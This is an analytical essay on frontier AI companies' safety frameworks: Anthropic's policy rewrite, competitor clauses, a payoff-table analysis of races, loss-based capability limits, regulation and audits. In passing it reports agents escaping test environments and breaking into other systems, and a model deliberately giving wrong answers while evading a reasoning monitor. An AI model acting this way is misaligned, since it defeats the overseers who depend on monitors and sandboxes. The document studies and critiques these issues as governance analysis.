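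In his view, the old policy failed because one list of requirements served three purposes. It described what would make AI safe worldwide, provided the standard for assessing Anthropic's risks, and set the work plan for its staff. A requirement that is right for the whole world may be impossible for one company to meet, and so doesn't belong in its work plan. The new policy gives each purpose its own document or section: recommendations for the industry, risk reports, and a roadmap of goals.

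Karnofsky also defends the timing of the revision. Anthropic could have kept the old text until it was about to cross a threshold, and then used the escape clause. He thinks this would have taught other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, and that it is better to change a rule on principle, before a crisis. This is a good argument for revising early, and it is consistent with the test about waiting models. But it is weakened by the fact that the rewrite removed the lower research threshold just as the company was finding it difficult to rule out that its models had reached it.

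Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is dishonourable. Otherwise, he says, companies will learn to promise much less at the start, as he would have done had he foreseen the reaction. He has a point, since nobody in 2023 could have written rules that would still fit in 2026. But a promise is useful because it holds when the company would later prefer to do something else. If outsiders reconsidered the merits from scratch every time, the company would be bound only by its current opinion. Some presumption against loosening is needed, and Karnofsky himself thinks revisions should face some friction.

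Williams and Freund, giving their own views in a piece for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. If Anthropic had reached a threshold without the required safeguards, they write, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim that its own contribution to the risk was small. They prefer a third option, which is to drop the commitment, explain why, and offer more transparency in return.

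They still expect drawbacks. A company that had promised to pause would have faced public scrutiny, and perhaps a regulator, if it released a model without adequate protection. A risk report announcing that the danger is high but the company is going ahead will not cause the same alarm. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They would have liked Anthropic to keep more firm promises of a less burdensome kind, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain ability. They are also unsure whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet its remaining commitments.

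Much of the disagreement depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its old promise to pause. Williams and Freund already doubted that it would, so they think little was lost. Someone who had put the chance at 80% would think the public lost a great deal of protection in exchange for some documents. Nobody can now find out who was right, because Anthropic changed the promise before having to keep it.

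Events since February offer some support to both sides. In November Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold, an admission that could have forced a pause under the old policy. Karnofsky had predicted that such admissions would be easier to make once they no longer carried ruinous consequences. For the critics, the declaration shows what the public gave up, since Anthropic now responds under the new policy with goals and reports.

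Later that month, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models, though no rule required it to. So a company can pause without having promised to, as the April revision had pointed out. But Anthropic chose both the reason for the pause and the conditions for ending it, and the pause did not apply to development.

Anthropic's record on the new goals is good so far, though short. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do the same, with only moderate confidence that it could do so by January 2027. It reports that it succeeded in October, based on a comparison it designed and graded itself.

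## Keeping to a threshold when competitors do not

A developer that holds back a model because it has reached a threshold loses customers and part of its lead, and a competitor may release an equally dangerous model the same month. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and cited it as the reason it dropped its implied promise to pause. Whether that is a good reason depends on what each developer gains by going ahead and how much risk one developer can remove by itself.

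### The incentive to go ahead

Suppose developers A and B each have a model past the same threshold. The table rates the four outcomes, with A's score first and higher scores better. (These numbers are invented.)

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A goes ahead** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer does best when both hold back. A developer that holds back alone does worst, because it loses its lead and still faces the danger from the other's model. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* to A and going ahead is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so A should hold back if *q* is above 50%. In this version, the developers mostly need assurance, meaning a way to check what the other is doing.

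Now suppose that having the only such model on the market is worth 4 instead of 2. Going ahead is then worth 1 more than holding back, whatever B does. Both developers go ahead and score 1, though each would have scored 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 1 for going ahead would solve it. Assurance doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its competitor will hold back still gains by going ahead.

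More competitors also make the first version harder. If A needs all of them to hold back, and gives each an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is 59% with five competitors and 48% with seven. A would hold back with five competitors but go ahead with seven, even though it trusts each one just as much.

### When the argument holds, and when it excuses anything

In the earlier example of three companies with unguarded models, attackers always use the strongest model available. Company A has the weakest model and company C the strongest. If A withdraws its model, the public is no safer. If C withdraws its model, the added risk falls from 2,600 in a million a year to 1,800 until another company catches up. If C has a four-month lead, withdrawing the model averts a risk of about 270 in a million.

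A company that is behind can reasonably argue that its competitors would cross the threshold anyway, but this argument is weak for the company in front. Anthropic counters in its policy that a careful developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. That could be true, but it depends on what the company does with its lead, and outsiders can ask for evidence of this.

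The argument is also a much better excuse for releasing a model than for safeguarding it weakly. Company C could avert the same 800 in a million by adding safeguards that attackers couldn't get past, while keeping most of its customers.

A developer that keeps to its threshold can reduce the risk of accidents inside its own company almost regardless of what competitors do. Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance each year of losing control of a model in training, with catastrophic results. The total risk is about 3% a year, and any one of them can cut it to about 2% by stopping, whatever the others do. The Hugging Face break-in resulted from OpenAI's own testing, and OpenAI could have prevented it without any competitor's cooperation.

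If a company never says where it would stop, it can cite less careful competitors to justify releasing a model at any level of danger. Those competitors can say the same about it, so all of them can use the argument at once. A company that relies on this argument should at least name the competitor, show how close that competitor is to the same capability and how weak its safeguards are, and state a level of risk at which it would stop regardless of what others do.

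A developer that holds back alone can also lose less than the table suggests. While OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold in August 2026, the company continued its smaller runs and testing, kept serving customers, and still released Astra within weeks. But the hold was short, so it is weak evidence of how much a developer would lose in one lasting a year.

### What the companies have written down

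OpenAI and Anthropic have both put clauses about competitors into their frameworks.

| Clause | When it applies | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, marginal risk | A competitor has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower the safeguards it requires, on conditions |
| Anthropic, in the lead | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
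| Anthropic, careful competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their protection, and delays until it can |
| Anthropic, a better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better measure, at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, without promising to delay |

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done. It may then lower its requirements only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, says publicly that it is doing so, and stays more protective than the competitor.

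The last condition still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal. If a competitor's safeguards deny help to 20% of attackers and OpenAI's deny it to 90%, OpenAI could drop to 21% and still be more protective. If every developer had the same clause, the others could end up only slightly more protective than the most careless one. That leaves the condition about overall risk to prevent this, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

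A competitor's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions through the company's Safety Advisory Group, which considers the baseline risk from other developers' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this has changed a decision, so outsiders might never find out.

Fortune reported in April 2025 that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The clause also fits badly with a later statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. When OpenAI rewrites its framework, it could settle the matter by deleting the clause or by publishing the evidence it would need before invoking the clause.

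Anthropic's first two commitments for models past its automated-research threshold don't cover the hardest case. Suppose Anthropic is in a close race with two competitors, one careful and one careless. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because one competitor is careless. A developer is most tempted to go ahead in this situation, but Anthropic promises only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

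All three commitments also depend on good evidence about other companies, which Anthropic expects to lack in many cases. Without that evidence, it is free to proceed. This is the reverse of the rule it once applied to its own models, which it had to treat as past a threshold unless it could show otherwise.

The commitment about careful competitors, a promise to hold back if everyone else does, is still useful. If every developer made it and could verify the others' conduct, all would hold back in the first version of the game. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause only allows the company to loosen its requirements in response to competitors.

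As another protection, Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise management decides and then informs them. When marginal risk does play a major role, the report must also describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, which makes it harder for the company to complain about the race without trying to end it.

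Management could avoid the extra analysis without breaking this rule. The analysis is required only if Anthropic determines that the risk from such models across the industry is high, and the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role. If a report rated the absolute risk as low, nobody would have to decide that.

### The proposals for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers restrain themselves together. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, as measured by its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. To calculate this, developers give the model text it hasn't seen, record the probability it assigned to each piece of text (or token) that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Better predictions produce a lower loss. With natural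 logarithms, a model that gave the right token a 50% chance every time would have a loss of about 0.69.

According to figures that OpenAI published and Stanciuc reported, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and the company's latest models are below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Capability thresholds cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, so the main attraction of a limit on loss is that it would also stop a model with unforeseen dangers.

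Developers would promise not to pass the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. As an example of a suitable milestone, Pachocki suggests a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. This makes sense because a monitor of today's kind caught few of Astra's deliberate wrong answers when OpenAI told the model to avoid detection.

There may not be much time to agree on details. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old pace and less than eight months at the new one.

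On November 30 OpenAI followed with *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before each increase in capability. They also defend competition, which they say drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

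#### Is loss a good thing to limit?

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone.

Pretraining loss does not reflect the gains from later reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

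OpenAI's data support this objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on loss would have reflected hardly any of the progress between them.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if only pretraining were limited. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

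The figures are also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, so each token is easier to predict. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 120 on the same page. If one splits the page into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60, and the second would seem much closer to any limit. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character. They would also need a shared text that no model had trained on, since OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

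Loss can still be useful. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, speaking personally, considers a limit based on loss much better than one based on computing power, which misses gains in efficiency. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last would also cause disputes, since METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about it despite having the same data.

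#### What the proposals leave open

Stanciuc notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities may appear, and developers might want to stop well before it.

The test for moving past a limit has no pass mark either. A developer could set one by instructing its model to sabotage tasks secretly and requiring the monitor to catch at least 99% of the attempts. By the 3/*n* rule, the monitor would need to catch all of about 300 independent attempts to show that catch rate with 95% confidence. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage tested.

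Nobody is responsible for enforcing the limits. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan understands it, each lab would adopt them individually. Published loss figures could provide assurance if someone verified them, but a lab that went ahead anyway would face no penalty. This arrangement might be enough in the first version of the game, but it would fail in the second.

Altman has linked the proposal to the White House accord of September 29, in which companies agreed to develop safety standards. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord covers independent audits and that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could become the missing enforcer, but the accord is voluntary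 and no Chinese developer signed it.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair to the text as it stands, because OpenAI calls the limits "evolving" and a limit without a number can be raised as fast as the models improve. But OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its loss figures, a disadvantage that a company wanting only good publicity could have avoided. Separately from the November proposals, it has also asked governments to set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop. A government could impose the penalty that the companies can't impose on one another.

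### What the law requires

So far, American states have mostly regulated the publication of thresholds and left their content to the companies.

| Law | Main duty | Does it bind the content of a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, and explain material changes within 30 days | No, the company chooses the level |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | No |
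| Illinois, Senate Bill 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No, but an outsider examines the company's practice |
| EU, AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Partly, because the European Commission can reject a company's judgement |

Under the California and New York laws, a company can loosen a threshold for any reason it is willing to publish, including that its competitors have gone ahead. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company can't invent a reason. But it has 30 days to explain a change to its framework, which lets it release a model the day after the change and publish its reason weeks later. Anthropic holds itself to a stricter rule and publishes each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

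The duty to follow a published framework is more important than the duty to explain changes, because it makes a voluntary promise legally binding for as long as the promise stands. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that promised an unconditional pause would break the law by going ahead, while one whose promise included a clause about competitors could do so legally.

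The fines are small compared with the money at stake. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation. In the earlier example, unnecessary safeguards cost $50 million, so a company that thought only about money would rather pay the fine than accept the delay. Damage to its reputation and to its later dealings with the state might deter it more.

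Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first such state requirement. The audits will help most if auditors can examine the tests behind a decision. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a very loose threshold could pass every year.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, enough to change the answer in the payoff table. The Commission doesn't set the threshold, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require a specific one.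 But the Commission can tell a company that its measures are inadequate, which no American state can do under these three laws.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the strongest law would not apply during testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

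### Outside ratings and audits

Outsiders can compare companies without waiting for a regulator. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management, scored twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It used 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries, in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

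The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to put a number on the risk they would tolerate, to specify the capability at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

SaferAI also calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best existing practice on each criterion. Even the highest scorer could therefore have gained 17 points by copying measures already in use at other companies. This weakens the excuse that competition makes better policies impossible, though a measure may be harder for some companies to adopt than for others.

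The ratings apply to documents from 2025, several of which have since changed. They are also based on what companies wrote, so a developer could score well with a strict framework that its staff ignored. Detecting this would require an audit of the company's conduct.

Roughly every year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether the company kept to the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that a risk report came out late, that the board never gave a required approval, or that the company changed its policy without recording the differences. Such a review would have caught the tests that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024.

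The reviewer's role doesn't include judging whether a threshold is set at the right level, whether Anthropic was right to find that its July models hadn't crossed one, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

Anthropic assigns those questions to a separate review of its risk reports, in which outside experts assess the reasoning and publish their disagreements. Anthropic must hold this review if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so if it wrongly decides that one hasn't, that error could also prevent the automatic review that might have caught it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic doesn't yet require them to finish before the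 board and the trust consider the report, so they may publish their objections after the company has acted.
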